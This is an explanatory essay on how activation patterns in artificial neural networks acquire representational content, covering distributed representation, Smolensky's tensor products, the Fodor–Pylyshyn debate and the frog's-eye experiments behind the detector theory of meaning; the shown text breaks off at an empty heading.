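# How patterns of activation in neural networks come to have content, and the detector theory of meaning

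## Networks, patterns of activation and what it is for them to have content

An artificial neural network is a system of many simple units that pass numbers to one another. Each unit's number at a given moment is its activation, and the list of these numbers across a group of units is an activation pattern. Such networks recognise faces, turn print into speech and write text, and researchers routinely describe their activation patterns as representing things such as vowels, faces and family relations. A theory of content has to explain why a list of numbers is about a vowel rather than about something else or nothing, and what determines whether it represents the world correctly.

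The simplest theory holds that a state means whatever reliably sets it off. It is modelled on cells in the frog's eye that respond to small moving things. On rival theories, a state's meaning depends on its function, on how the rest of the system uses it, or on its place among other states. Philosophers developed most of these theories for animals and people, but trained networks are useful for testing them because an investigator can read every number in the network.

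### Units, weights and vectors

Units affect one another through connections, and each connection has a strength, its weight. Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, gave the rule in its plainest form: the influence of one unit on another is the sending unit's activation times the weight between them. A positive weight pushes the receiving unit up and a negative weight pushes it down. The receiving unit adds up these influences and puts the total through a fixed function, which often squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. If yᵢ is the activation of unit i, and wⱼᵢ the weight on the connection from i to j, then the total input to unit j is

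xⱼ = Σᵢ wⱼᵢ yᵢ

and a common choice for the activation of j is yⱼ = 1/(1 + e^(−xⱼ)). Suppose that units with activations 0.8 and 0.5 feed a third unit through weights of 2 and −1. The total is 1.6 − 0.5 = 1.1, and the third unit's activation comes out at about 0.75. A unit does nothing more than this. Since all the units do much the same simple sum, the differences between what one network can do and what another can do lie mostly in the weights.

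Units usually come in layers. The input units receive their activations from outside the network, the output units hold the network's answer, and any units in between are hidden units. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* compares input units to sensory neurons, output units to motor neurons, and hidden units to all other neurons.

Mathematically, the state of a layer is a vector. Bechtel and Abrahamsen (2002), in *Connectionism and the Mind*, note that the activation pattern across n units specifies a direction and a length in an n-dimensional space. Three units with activations 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4 specify a point in ordinary three-dimensional space. A layer of a thousand units specifies a point in a space that nobody can picture, but the same geometry applies, so some patterns lie close together and others far apart. Bechtel and Abrahamsen also distinguish two things that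 are often confused in talk of "the information in a network": activations, which are temporary and change with every input, and weights, which last and enable the network to handle all the inputs it has trained on. A claim that a network represents a dog could therefore be about either a temporary pattern of activation or a lasting ability.

### Learning from errors

In early networks with intermediate units, the designers fixed the connections into those units by hand. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, described a procedure that finds the weights automatically. The trainer supplies a set of cases, each an input vector paired with the output vector that the network ought to produce. The network runs on each input, and the procedure measures how far its actual outputs y fall from the desired outputs d:

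E = ½ Σ (y − d)²

where the sum runs over all the cases and all the output units. Calculus then gives, for every weight in the network, the rate at which E would rise if that weight rose a little. For an output unit the calculation starts from the difference y − d. For a hidden unit it starts from results already in hand for the units above it: take each of those, multiply it by the weight that leads there, and add. The procedure works down layer by layer in this way and then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error, Δw = −ε ∂E/∂w, with ε setting the size of the step. Many repetitions bring the outputs close to the targets.

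The desired value d enters this arithmetic only at the output units, so hidden units have no targets of their own. Smolensky remarked that nobody ever "tells" them what their values should be, even during training. Rumelhart and colleagues concluded that the learning procedure has to determine when each hidden unit will be active, and wrote, "This amounts to deciding what these units should represent."

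That sentence presupposes a theory of meaning, perhaps two. If what a unit represents depends only on when it becomes active, then the unit means the conditions that activate it, as in the detector theory. But Rumelhart and colleagues also said that the hidden units must be active at the right times *in order to* help produce the right output, and one could just as well define a unit's meaning by how it helps produce that output.

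The smallest example in "Learning representations by back-propagating errors" is a network whose hidden units can each be said to represent several different things. The network had six input units, each on or off, two hidden units, and an output unit that was supposed to come on when the six-unit pattern was its own mirror image. It learned to do this after 1,425 sweeps through the 64 possible patterns. Weights from matching positions on either side of the midpoint were equal in size and opposite in sign, so the inputs from a symmetrical pattern cancelled out and left both hidden units off. The sizes of the weights were in the ratio 1:2:4, which gave each of the eight possible half-patterns a different total, so only its mirror image could cancel it. Any asymmetrical pattern turned on exactly one hidden unit, which then shut off the output unit. That hidden unit comes on only when the pattern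 lacks symmetry. It also comes on only when one particular half outweighs the other, in a code where the positions count for 1, 2 and 4. Its effect is also rather like an instruction to the output unit to switch off. All three descriptions are true of the unit, and nothing in the training procedure gives a reason to prefer one of them.

Rumelhart and colleagues trained a larger network on two family trees of identical shape, one English and one Italian, with twelve people in each. Given a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "has aunt", the network had to turn on the output units for the right people. After training on 100 of the 104 facts in the trees, it answered the remaining four correctly. The input coding gave each person a separate unit, so it did not group people by age or family. But when the researchers inspected the weights leading into one group of six hidden units, they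 found one unit that mainly tracked whether a person was English or Italian, another that tracked generation, and another that tracked the branch of the family. Four facts are a small test, but what these units track explains the network's success, because a network that sorts people by generation and branch can apply what it learned from one tree to the other.

### Content, vehicle and misrepresentation

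To say that a hidden unit represents generation is to say that it has content. In the encyclopedia entry *Mental Representation*, Martínez (2025) defines representations as parts of a cognitive system that stand for something else, often something outside the system. A representation's content is what it stands for, and its vehicle is the state or structure that carries the content, such as the firing of some neurons or an activation pattern. Many contents can be true or false. For these, Egan, in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, uses the term "satisfaction condition" for the condition under which the state represents accurately. A state is veridical when its satisfaction condition holds, and it misrepresents when it has content but the condition fails.

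Suppose a hidden red bulb lights a white wall, and a visitor takes the wall to be red. The vehicle is a pattern of activity in the visitor's brain, and its content is that the wall is red. Since the wall is white, the state misrepresents it. A pebble cannot misrepresent anything, because it has no content. Philosophers of mind broadly agree that a theory of content has to allow for misrepresentation. Egan ties this demand to another, that a theory should assign definite contents. Unless the theory specifies exactly what must be the case for a state to be accurate, we cannot use it to tell when the state misrepresents.

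Some states function to bring something about rather than to report anything. Martínez calls their content imperative. They go wrong the way bad orders do, which differs from the way reports go wrong. The hidden unit that shuts off the output in the symmetry network might be an example.

The "error" in back-propagation measures how far a network's output is from the trainer's target, not whether the output is true. A network trained on mislabelled pictures may have zero error even though its outputs are false of every picture. Hidden units have no targets, so if their states can misrepresent, the standard for counting them as mistaken must come from something other than the training procedure.

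The question of which state carries a content is easily confused with the question of what gives the state that content. Egan's example of an adding machine separates the two. One mapping, from the machine's physical states to numerals, identifies the vehicles of content. A second, from numerals to numbers, assigns their contents. The machine's operation depends only on the vehicles, since the states for 2 and 3 cause the state for 5 through their physical make-up. One can therefore identify every vehicle without knowing what they mean. If each state stood for twice its usual number, the machine would still add correctly, because the states for 2, 3 and 5 would then stand for 4, 6 and 10.

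Researchers disagree about which features of a network are the vehicles that carry content. Candidates include the activation of a single unit, the pattern of activation across a layer, and the weights. Smolensky held that patterns over many units carry the meanings of everyday concepts, with each unit taking part in many patterns. Such representations are called distributed, as opposed to local representations, which have a unit for each item. Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, argues against expecting a single answer and would allow several kinds of vehicle within one network. Investigators may also call a state a representation when it is not one. Martínez calls the question of whether a state is a representation the representational status question, and reports that many theorists treat it as largely independent of what a given representation means, though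 others think the two questions have to be tackled together.

### An observer's label and the system's own content

A person can estimate how long a tree lived by counting the rings in its stump, and to that person the rings represent years. Martínez uses this example to show what is odd about calling the rings representations. Nothing in the tree reads them, so they represent nothing to any part of the tree. A common remedy is to require that a representation have a consumer, a part of the system that takes it as input and uses it.

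Computer programs raise the same difficulty. SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd developed at MIT in 1968, moved virtual blocks in response to typed commands. Its symbol for a block referred to blocks because Winograd wrote the program that way. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) connects this kind of programmed meaning to a worry that Stevan Harnad raised in 1990. A system that knows no language, given a Chinese dictionary written entirely in Chinese, could go from one string of characters to the next forever without learning what any of them refers to. People who use a symbolic program connect its symbols to the world themselves, so the meaning is theirs, and Coelho Mollo and Millière write that without an interpreter there is none.

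An interpreter assigns less of the content in a trained network. The researchers who built the family-tree network stipulated that one input unit stood for Colin and another for "has aunt", but they stipulated nothing for the hidden units. The issue hardly comes up for networks without hidden units. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, say that such networks have no internal representation and that the coding provided by the outside world has to suffice. Hidden units either have no content or get it from something other than their designers' stipulations, such as what activates them, what they do for the network, or the history of their training. Large language models present the same choice on a much larger scale, and it is harder because many of them have trained only on text. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground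 real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, therefore asks whether such models can represent anything before asking what they represent. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that some of them can, through their causal and historical relations to the world.

One way to avoid the choice is to say that labels applied after training are all the content there is. Egan holds roughly this view about the brain. On that account the vehicles are real, but content is a gloss that theorists add to help explain what the system does. The states have to track the things that the theorist assigns to them, and the theorist must be able to explain how the system uses those states. Within those limits, the theorist chooses the content that suits the explanation. Egan's *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation* concludes that the same kind of state might have had a different content,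 or none. Martínez objects that leaving such choices to scientists yields only a theory of what brain activity represents *for scientists*, rather than an account of what it represents for the system that hosts it. The disagreement depends largely on whether content explains anything. Egan holds that a full description of the computation, together with the facts about what its states vary with, already accounts for the system's successes and failures. If that is right, no explanation needs a state's "own" content. Those who disagree have to find a success or a failure that the computation and those facts leave unexplained.

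### A frog with two units

A very small network makes these disputes easier to follow. The one below is invented, and its numbers were not learned through training or measured in an animal, though the feeding behaviour of real frogs is a standard example in the literature. When something appears in front of the network's eye, two units take on activations.

| What is in front of the eye | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Sum | Does the network snap? |
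|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.2 | Yes |
| Beetle | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.2 | Yes |
| Twig | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | No |
| Shadow | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | No |

The snap rule requires the two activations to sum to more than 1. Each row is a vector with two components, so we can plot all four on graph paper, with the fly at (0.9, 0.3) and the beetle at (0.3, 0.9). Unlike the tree, this network has a consumer, since the snap rule takes the two activations as input and acts on them. The rule has no other input, so the network would behave the same way if the left-hand column, which contains an observer's labels, were blank.

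## Why meaning is assigned to a whole pattern and not to single units

The invented frog snaps at flies and beetles and ignores twigs and shadows. If anything in it represents prey, some state must differ between those two pairs in a way the snap rule can use, and neither unit has such a state on its own. Ranked from highest to lowest activation of unit 1, the objects are fly (0.9), twig (0.7), beetle (0.3) and shadow (0.1), so prey alternates with non-prey. The order for unit 2 is beetle, shadow, fly, twig, which also alternates. Any cut-off on a single unit therefore puts at least one object on the wrong side. The snap rule instead uses the sum of the two activations, which sorts all four correctly.

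Single units carry some information about prey. Unit 1 averages 0.6 for prey and 0.4 for other objects. An observer who could read its exact value could identify the object, since 0.9 occurs only with a fly and 0.3 only with a beetle, and then look up whether that object was prey. A receiving unit can't do this lookup. Its activation rises or falls steadily with its input, so from unit 1 alone it can only separate high values from low ones. The case for assigning meaning to whole patterns therefore depends on what the rest of the network can do with a state, as well as on what the state correlates with in the world.

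### Local and distributed representation

In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) call a representation distributed rather than local if a pattern over many units represents each item and each unit takes part in representing many items. The second condition is needed because ten units that came on together for bathrooms and never for anything else would amount to a local representation with nine redundant units.

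Coarse coding is a kind of distributed representation in which each unit responds to a wide range of cases and the ranges overlap. Suppose a network must use 100 units to record the position of one dot on a square. A local scheme divides the square into a grid of 100 cells with a unit for each, which distinguishes ten positions along each side. A coarse scheme gives each unit a large circle, scatters the circles over the square so that they overlap, and turns a unit on whenever the dot is inside its circle. Any one active unit locates the dot only roughly, but the dot must lie in the small region where all the active circles overlap.

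To compare the two, move the dot along the line and count how often the pattern changes. It changes whenever the dot enters or leaves a circle, so about twice for each circle on its path, and the line cuts every circle whose centre lies within one radius of it. If the square has sides of length 1 and the circles a radius of 0.2, that is about 40 circles (ignoring the edges of the square) and 80 changes, against the grid's ten positions. For n units, radius r and a space of k dimensions, Hinton and colleagues derived the accuracy

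a ∝ n r^(k−1)

whereas the accuracy of a local scheme grows only as the kth root of n. In six dimensions, doubling the radius multiplies the accuracy by 2⁵, or 32. It seems odd that vaguer units should make a more exact representation. The explanation is that a grid unit is on for only 1% of the dot's possible positions and so conveys little, about 0.08 bits, where a unit that is on half the time conveys a full bit.

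The limits of coarse coding affect what a pattern can mean. When several dots are close together, many different arrangements could activate the same units, so Hinton and colleagues recommended circles about as wide as the usual gap between dots. Nearby dots also produce similar patterns, which tend to have similar effects on other units. The scheme is therefore useful only where similar things should produce similar responses.

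Researchers use the word "distributed" in several senses, which the philosopher Tim van Gelder sorted out in 1991, according to the LibreTexts textbook chapter *Local versus Distributed Representations*. Often it means only that a representation extends over many units. This explains why a network can keep working after losing one unit, but the definition also fits a mental image laid out across a patch of cortex, which is not usually called distributed. Van Gelder preferred a definition based on superposition. Two contents are superposed when the same resources represent both. His thesis, *Distributed Representation*, allows a single point in the space of possible states to represent many contents at once.

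In the frog, subtracting unit 2's activation from unit 1's gives 0.6 for the fly and the twig, and −0.6 for the beetle and the shadow. The same two numbers therefore divide the objects in two independent ways, by their sum and by their difference. The snap rule uses only the sum, so nothing in the frog responds to the difference, although an observer can find it in the pattern. Whether the difference counts as a second content depends on whether content requires a consumer.

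Superposition comes in degrees and has drawbacks. For example, according to LibreTexts, a Hopfield network, which stores memories as stable patterns over a shared set of units, can hold only about 0.18 memories per unit, or about 18 in a network of 100 units. The term "superposition" has since acquired a narrower use, for packing more features into a layer than it has units. In a 2023 note, the AI company Anthropic distinguished this from "composition", which means building representations out of independent features, and argued that there is a trade-off between the two.

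Superposition is not unique to neural networks either. LibreTexts points out that many older symbolic models also satisfy the definition, because they represent a concept as a set of features and use the same feature in many concepts. In *Superpositional connectionism*, the philosopher Andy Clark conceded that distribution alone is not what matters about networks. He thought the difference lay in whole systems of superposed representations, and that it shows up mainly while a network is learning or when it later trains on something new.

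### The argument for patterns

Smolensky hypothesized that patterns of activation carry the meanings of everyday concepts. His hypothesis is about the mental processes behind perception, fluent speech and other skills that people exercise without consciously following rules. The argument for it has five steps.

1. A system that copes with something as complicated as language must get its power from complicated operations on its elements, from complicated meanings for those elements, or from both.
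2. Traditional programs use symbols with roughly the meanings of ordinary words. They can afford such simple meanings because a program may do almost anything with a symbol.
3. A unit in a network can only take a weighted sum and put it through a fixed function.
4. If each unit meant what a word means, and each weight measured how strongly two words are associated, the network might model how quickly people name words, but not how they answer questions or judge grammar.
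5. So in a network that can do those harder things, the states with everyday meanings are patterns over many units, which interact in far more complicated ways than single units do.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth step, which Smolensky asserted more than argued, since he aimed to formulate the approach and leave others to judge its scientific merits. The fifth step is also slightly too strong, because the argument does not rule out a network with a unit for each word and thousands of other units in between.

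An example from Hinton and colleagues shows more exactly what simple units can and cannot do. In a tiny language, each string consists of w or l, then i or e, then g or f, and only "wig" and "leg" are words. If each letter in each position has its own unit, every string produces a different pattern. But no choice of weights from these units will turn a decision unit on for the words and leave it off for everything else. If "wig" and "leg" both push the decision unit over its threshold, their totals add up to more than twice the threshold. "Weg" and "lig" contain the same letters between them, so their totals add up to the same amount, and at least one must pass the threshold too. Adding one unit for "wi" and another for "le" solves the problem. A pattern can therefore be unique to an item without enabling the decision unit to respond to that item correctly.

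Using one unit for each word would also have solved that problem, so Hinton and colleagues needed other reasons to prefer patterns. One is that patterns allow generalisation. Suppose a network learns that chimpanzees like onions by changing the weights leading out of the units in the chimpanzee pattern. If the gorilla pattern shares many of those units, the network becomes more likely to output that gorillas like onions too. If it later learns that gibbons and orang-utans dislike onions, the corrections mostly affect the weights from units shared by all apes, so liking onions remains associated with the part of the pattern peculiar to chimpanzees. With one unit per species, the designer would have to add another process to get these effects.

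They also trained a network to produce the "meanings" of 20 three-letter words. Each meaning was an arbitrary selection from 30 semantic units. The letters connected to these units only through a layer of 20 intermediate units, each of which helped represent many words. After long training, the network got the whole meaning right 99.9% of the time. Removing any one intermediate unit typically made several words slightly less reliable but didn't eliminate any single word. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network made 140 errors, and in 83 of those it produced exactly the meaning of another word.

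The researchers damaged the network by adding noise to its connections, which reduced its accuracy to 64.3%, and then retrained it with a few words left out. Performance on the omitted words also improved, even though the pairings were random and the other words gave no clue to them. Every weight helps to store every word, so removing noise for some words removes it for the rest. A network with a separate unit for each word would not recover like this. This is good evidence that the vehicle for a word in this network was a pattern. It does not show why the pattern had its meaning, because the researchers had assigned the meanings themselves.

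### A network of rooms

Also in 1986, Rumelhart, Smolensky, McClelland and Hinton built a network that became the best-known illustration of the thesis. They asked two people to imagine kitchens, offices, living rooms, bedrooms and bathrooms and to say which of 40 descriptions fitted each room. The descriptions included having a ceiling, an oven, a desk or a bathtub, and being small. The network had one unit for each description. The weight between two units was positive if their descriptions tended to fit the same rooms, and negative if one tended to exclude the other.

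The researchers held one or two units on and let the others raise and lower one another's activations until these stopped changing. With "ceiling" and "bathtub" on, the network settled into a pattern with units such as "toilet" on and units such as "oven" off. That pattern is recognizable as a bathroom, although none of the 40 units stands for bathrooms. With "bed" and "sofa" on, the network settled into something like a large, fancy bedroom. A scheme with one unit per type of room would have needed an extra unit for this blend.

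The word "bathroom" is the researchers' label for the final pattern, and nothing in the network goes on to use that pattern as a whole. An observer could also have guessed the type of room from the "toilet" unit alone. The units in the distributed representation of a bathroom are themselves local representations of ovens, toilets and bathtubs, so whether a scheme counts as distributed depends on which items one asks about.

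The way the network settles can also lead to errors. In Hinton and colleagues' description of such systems, each unit stands for a small feature of an item, called a microfeature, and each weight stands for a plausible "microinference" from one microfeature to another. A stable pattern violates fewer of these inferences than neighbouring patterns do. The network would therefore fill in a toilet for a bathroom that lacked one, by the same process that fills in toilets that are there. Hinton and colleagues accepted that such a system has no sharp line between remembering something and plausibly reconstructing it, and thought the same was true of people.

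### Coffee in a cup, a can, a tree and a man

If a concept is a pattern, we should be able to find the pattern for coffee. Smolensky suggested finding it by subtraction, in an example that Lormand (1991) sets out in detail in *Connectionist Languages of Thought*. In the pattern for a cup with coffee, the active units stand for microfeatures such as an upright container, a hot liquid, a burnt odour, and a brown liquid touching porcelain. Turning off every unit that this pattern shares with the pattern for a cup without coffee should leave the pattern for coffee.

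In a traditional symbolic system, removing the empty cup from "with(cup, coffee)" leaves the same symbol that occurs in "with(can, coffee)". In the network, removing the empty cup leaves a pattern representing a hot brown liquid with a burnt odour and curved sides and bottom, touching porcelain, which is coffee as found in a cup. Subtracting an empty can from a can with coffee leaves burnt-smelling granules stacked in a cylinder. Subtracting a tree from a tree with coffee leaves brown beans hanging in mid-air. Subtracting a man from a man with coffee leaves a cup with coffee, which is what the first subtraction started from.

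So there are at least four patterns for coffee, and Smolensky said that they share only a "family resemblance". Representations vary even more in other networks. *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism* (Stich, 1994) describes a network by Jeffrey Elman that takes in words one at a time and predicts the next. The preceding words make up so much of its internal representation of the current word that each occurrence of a word has its own representation.

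Lormand denied that these shifting patterns mean coffee at all. If one unit means a hot liquid and another means a burnt odour, the two together are most naturally read as meaning a hot liquid *and* a burnt odour. On that reading, the remainder from the cup means a hot brown liquid of a certain smell and shape, and would mean this in any context. As a test, Lormand asked whether the "cup with coffee" pattern would also come on for a cup of dry coffee granules. By Smolensky's own description it would not, so the label "cup with coffee" is too generous.

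Lormand also asked what the patterns in the family have in common. The liquid and the granules both smell burnt, but the beans on the tree do not. A system with only these patterns would not represent the three as the same stuff. To do that, Lormand argued, it would need another symbol that it could apply to all three, and that symbol would be a representation of coffee that stays the same in every context.

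The demand for something in common is fair, but a shared effect could meet it as well as a shared symbol. The frog's patterns for a fly (0.9, 0.3) and a beetle (0.3, 0.9) differ on both units, yet the frog treats them alike because both sum to 1.2. Similarly, if the rest of a network responded in the same way to the patterns for liquid, granules and beans whenever it mattered that they were coffee, that would be a reason to give the patterns a common meaning despite their different make-up. Smolensky's example specifies no such response. It shows that one concept *could* have many vehicles, but Lormand is right that it does not show that these particular vehicles have one meaning. Whether they do also depends on what fixes content. If a pattern's make-up fixes it, meaning changes with context, but if the pattern's effects fix it, meaning can stay the same while the make-up changes.

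### Do patterns have parts?

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn raised a more general objection. They agreed that the states of networks represent things, but objected that these representations lack the kind of structure sentences have. The written sentence "John loves Mary" has the word "John" as a literal part, and its meaning depends on what its parts mean and how they fit together. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that thoughts must be like this too, because the ability to think one thought comes with the ability to think related ones. Nobody can think that John loves Mary without being able to think that Mary loves John. One would expect this if both thoughts are built from the same parts, but if each is a separate unit, a creature might be able to think one and not the other.

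They did not think that moving from units to patterns made much difference. They were also unimpressed by microfeatures, which symbolic theories had long used in the study of speech sounds, vision and word meaning. A list of active features does not record who loves whom, because "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" have the same features. Hinton and colleagues had encountered a version of this difficulty, the binding problem, in schemes that record a dot's horizontal and vertical positions on separate sets of units. Two dots activate four units, and nothing shows which horizontal position goes with which vertical one.

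Lormand pointed out that Fodor and Pylyshyn's reasoning about units does not automatically extend to patterns. Their reasoning works if each thought has its own group of units, because a network could then have one group without having another. But distributed patterns for different thoughts can use the same units, and when they do, any network with the hardware for one thought has the hardware for the other. This does not yet show that a network able to produce the first pattern can also produce the second.

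Parts of a distributed pattern can have their own meaning. For example, the chimpanzee pattern includes the units that are active for all apes, and these units mean something like "ape". Hinton and colleagues saw that if shared units represent the relation between a type and its instances, they can't also represent the relation between a whole and its parts. They proposed combining the identity of each part with its role to form a new pattern, then adding these patterns together to represent the whole. The pattern for John-as-lover would then not contain the pattern for John.

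Smolensky turned this idea into a general method, the tensor product, in *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*. It is easiest to follow with invented numbers. Let John be (1, 2) and Mary (2, 1). Let the role of the one who loves be (0.6, 0.8), and the role of the one who is loved (0.8, −0.6). To put John in the lover's role, multiply each of his numbers by each of the role's numbers, which gives 0.6, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6. Mary in the other role gives 1.6, −1.2, 0.8 and −0.6. Adding the two lists position by position yields a pattern over four units:

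John loves Mary: (2.2, −0.4, 2.0, 1.0)

Mary loves John: (2.0, 1.0, 2.2, −0.4)

The two thoughts now have different patterns over the same units, and no unit represents John, Mary or either role on its own. We can still recover who does the loving in the first pattern by multiplying each pair of numbers by the corresponding numbers in the lover's role and adding the results: 2.2 × 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.8 = 1, and 2.0 × 0.6 + 1.0 × 0.8 = 2. This gives (1, 2), the vector for John. The recovery is exact because the two role vectors are at right angles and have length 1. The method allows any filler in any role, so a network that uses it and can form one of these patterns can also form the other.

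This answers the charge that patterns cannot have structure. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, also observed that structure could not be the real point of dispute, because connectionists had made numerous attempts to build structured representations. In his 1997 paper *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, Fodor replied that Smolensky's vectors only *encode* a structure of the traditional kind. The word "John" is present whenever a sentence containing it is, and can cause things, but John's pattern does not exist in the vector until something extracts it. On Fodor's view, the pattern therefore cannot explain how the system behaves.

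Lormand made a related argument against van Gelder, who had defended structured representations without literal parts. In Lormand's example, little clerks write out sentences on blackboards and store each one as a short code to save space. To reason with a sentence, they have to expand its code again, which brings back the parts. Lormand thought the same would hold for networks.

The four-unit example suggests that this is not always so. Suppose a receiving unit has the weights 0.6, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6. Its total is 5 for "John loves Mary" and 4 for "Mary loves John", so with a threshold of 4.5 it responds when John is the lover, and nothing has to write out John's pattern along the way. A single yes-or-no response is far from reasoning, and Lormand's argument may still hold for chains of inference in which the same John has to recur across several thoughts. But the response does depend on who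 fills which role, and on the pattern as a whole. This still leaves Fodor's demand for a guarantee, because the tensor product shows only that a network *can* be systematic, and he and Pylyshyn wanted to know why minds always are.

This dispute matters less to the question of which states have content than its length suggests, because both sides can accept that the vehicles are patterns over many units. Fodor and Pylyshyn hold that the patterns for whole thoughts must contain patterns for John and Mary as parts, while Smolensky holds that those constituents need only be recoverable.

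### What single units still mean

Opponents of the thesis can also argue that single units plainly have meanings. Smolensky agreed, and in *On the Connectionist Reduction of Conscious Rule Interpretation* (1987) he held only that these meanings are "considerably finer-grained" than those of conscious concepts. For instance, a network that turned English verbs into their past tenses represented "go" as a large pattern over features such as a rounded sound with a front sound before it and a back sound after it.

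If units have meanings, the meaning of a pattern might just be the combined meanings of its units, as Lormand supposed for coffee. This is true in coarse coding, where each active unit means that the dot is inside a certain circle, and the pattern means that the dot is inside all of those circles. The pattern is more specific than any single unit, but someone who knew what every unit meant could work out what the pattern meant.

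The frog does not fit this account. Suppose that an activation above 0.5 counts as high. Unit 1 is high for the fly and the twig, and unit 2 is high for the beetle and the shadow. The fly's pattern has unit 1 high and unit 2 low, which together mean "fly or twig", the wrong category. Identifying prey requires adding the two activations, because knowing only whether each unit is high or low is not enough. So if the two units represent "prey" at all, that content belongs to the pair and can't be derived from the meanings of the individual units.

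We could easily add a third unit that receives both activations and turns on when their sum exceeds 1. That unit would be a local representation of prey, and the snap rule is already very nearly such a unit. The same content can therefore belong to a pattern in one layer and to a single unit in the next, so anyone who claims that a network represents something "in a distributed way" has to specify the layer.

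Experiments differ on how much single units mean in networks that learn for themselves. In the family-tree network, one hidden unit mainly tracked generation. LibreTexts reports a dispute over brain damage that raised the same question. Neuropsychologists sometimes find one patient who has lost one ability and kept another, and a second patient with the opposite pattern. They tend to infer that each ability has its own place in the brain. Martha Farah showed in 1994 that damage to networks could produce similarly selective losses, and concluded that the inference was unsafe because networks have no such places. In 2005 Medler, Dawson and Kingstone tested whether networks do lack them. They trained a network with 16 hidden units on a logic problem and worked out what each hidden unit did. The network had developed some fairly local representations without anyone designing them in. When they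 removed the hidden units one at a time, the loss was more severe and specific the more local the unit's function was.

The defensible version of the thesis is therefore that a pattern can have a content that none of its units has, and that in some networks, such as the one with 20 words, what the network stores for an item is available only in patterns. It would be too strong to say that only patterns have meaning, or that every network spreads every everyday concept over many units.

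It also leaves open where this content comes from. Smolensky acknowledged that modellers usually borrowed their microfeatures from existing theories of the subject and adapted them to the task, so the modellers supplied the contents of those units. For networks that learn their own features, Stich listed questions that enthusiasts had neglected. The hidden activations change gradually during training, so when do they start to represent something? Does a better-trained network represent it to a greater degree? When, if ever, does the network *mis*represent a pattern it has learned to recognise? Stich asked these questions about whole activation patterns, but they are just as hard to answer for a single unit labelled "hot liquid".

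## The frog's eye and the detector theory of meaning

A modeller who labels a unit "hot liquid" has either decided in advance what will activate it or found out by observation. Physiologists can only find out by observation, so they show an animal many things, record which ones make a nerve cell fire, and name the cell after them. The detector theory bases an account of content on this practice, and its standard illustration comes from experiments on frogs.

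### Recording from the optic nerve

Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) observed in *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* that a frog will starve surrounded by food that doesn't move, but will leap at any small object that moves like an insect or a worm, including a dangled bit of meat. The frog's retina has about a million light receptors, which connect through a layer of intermediate cells to about half a million ganglion cells. The long fibres of these ganglion cells form the optic nerve. Each ganglion cell receives input from many thousands of receptors and shares most of them with its neighbours, so the nerve is badly suited to carrying a sharp point-by-point copy of the image.

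Earlier physiologists had tested these cells by shining small spots of light on the retina, and sorted them by whether they fired when a spot went on, when it went off, or both. Lettvin and colleagues suspected that spots were the wrong test. They compared the eye to a man who watches the clouds and reports them in code to a weather station. Anyone who can see the same sky can work out his code, but flashing lights at him will not reveal it. So they planned to show the frog things it would eat, things it would flee from, and geometrical shapes, and look for what the ones that made the cells fire had in common.

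They opened a small flap of bone to reach the optic nerve, or the part of the brain where it ends, and recorded from single fibres with a fine metal electrode. They placed a 14-inch-wide aluminium hemisphere in front of the eye and used a larger magnet on the outside to move objects attached to small magnets around its inner surface. Each fibre responded only to events within a limited patch of the view, called its receptive field. Apart from a small group that measured overall darkness, the fibres fell into four types.

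| Type of fibre | What makes it fire | Approximate width of receptive field |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast detector | A sharp edge of any shape, moving or stopped | 2° |
| Convexity detector | A small dark object with a curved or cornered outline | 7° |
| Moving-edge detector | Any visible edge, but only while it moves | 12° |
| Dimming detector | A fall in the amount of light | 15° |

The responses of all four fibre types changed little when the experimenters dimmed the lighting to about a three-hundredth of its original level. The fibres therefore measure something about the arrangement of light and dark rather than the amount of light.

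### "Bug perceivers"

The convexity detectors impressed the researchers most. These fibres fire when a dark object 3° across or smaller passes through their receptive field. If the object stops there, the firing continues for a long time, but a tenth of a second of darkness stops it permanently. A straight dark edge has no effect. When the researchers moved an 8° square into a field about 7° wide, the fibre did not fire if a side entered first, but responded well if a corner entered first. The response grew stronger as the outline became more sharply curved, until the object was about half as wide as the field.

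The object must also move relative to its background. A sheet of dots that moved as a whole produced little or no response, but when one dot moved relative to the others, the fibre responded as if that dot were alone. The researchers also waved a large colour photograph of grass and flowers, taken from a frog's point of view, in front of the eye, with no effect. When they used a magnet to move a fly-sized object, 1° across, over the photograph, they got an excellent response. When they fixed the object to the photograph and moved the two together, the response vanished.

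These controls rule out the simpler descriptions of the fibre as a detector of darkness, edges or motion. Lettvin and colleagues wrote that they had been tempted to call the convexity detectors "bug perceivers", and asked, "Could one better describe a system for detecting an accessible bug?" A sceptic might answer that "small dark moving thing" describes the same results without mentioning bugs. The fibres hardly responded to objects lighter than their background unless the objects cast a shadow, so they would presumably miss a pale insect on a dark leaf. The types of fibre also overlap, since some convexity detectors respond to edges that are only very slightly curved.

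Speaking of *a* bug detector also simplifies the frog, because many fibres with overlapping receptive fields perform each of the four operations. One insect therefore sets off many fibres at once, much as one dot falls inside many circles in coarse coding. The fibres run through the optic nerve in no particular order, but when they reach the tectum, the main visual area of a frog's brain, they spread out into four layers, one for each type. Each layer forms a continuous map of the retina, and the four maps line up. A tectal cell whose branches reach up through the layers therefore receives all four kinds of signal about the same part of the view. Lettvin and colleagues cut the optic nerve in several frogs and waited about three months for it to grow back. The fibres returned to their old regions of the map and to the correct layers.

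### Worms and anti-worms

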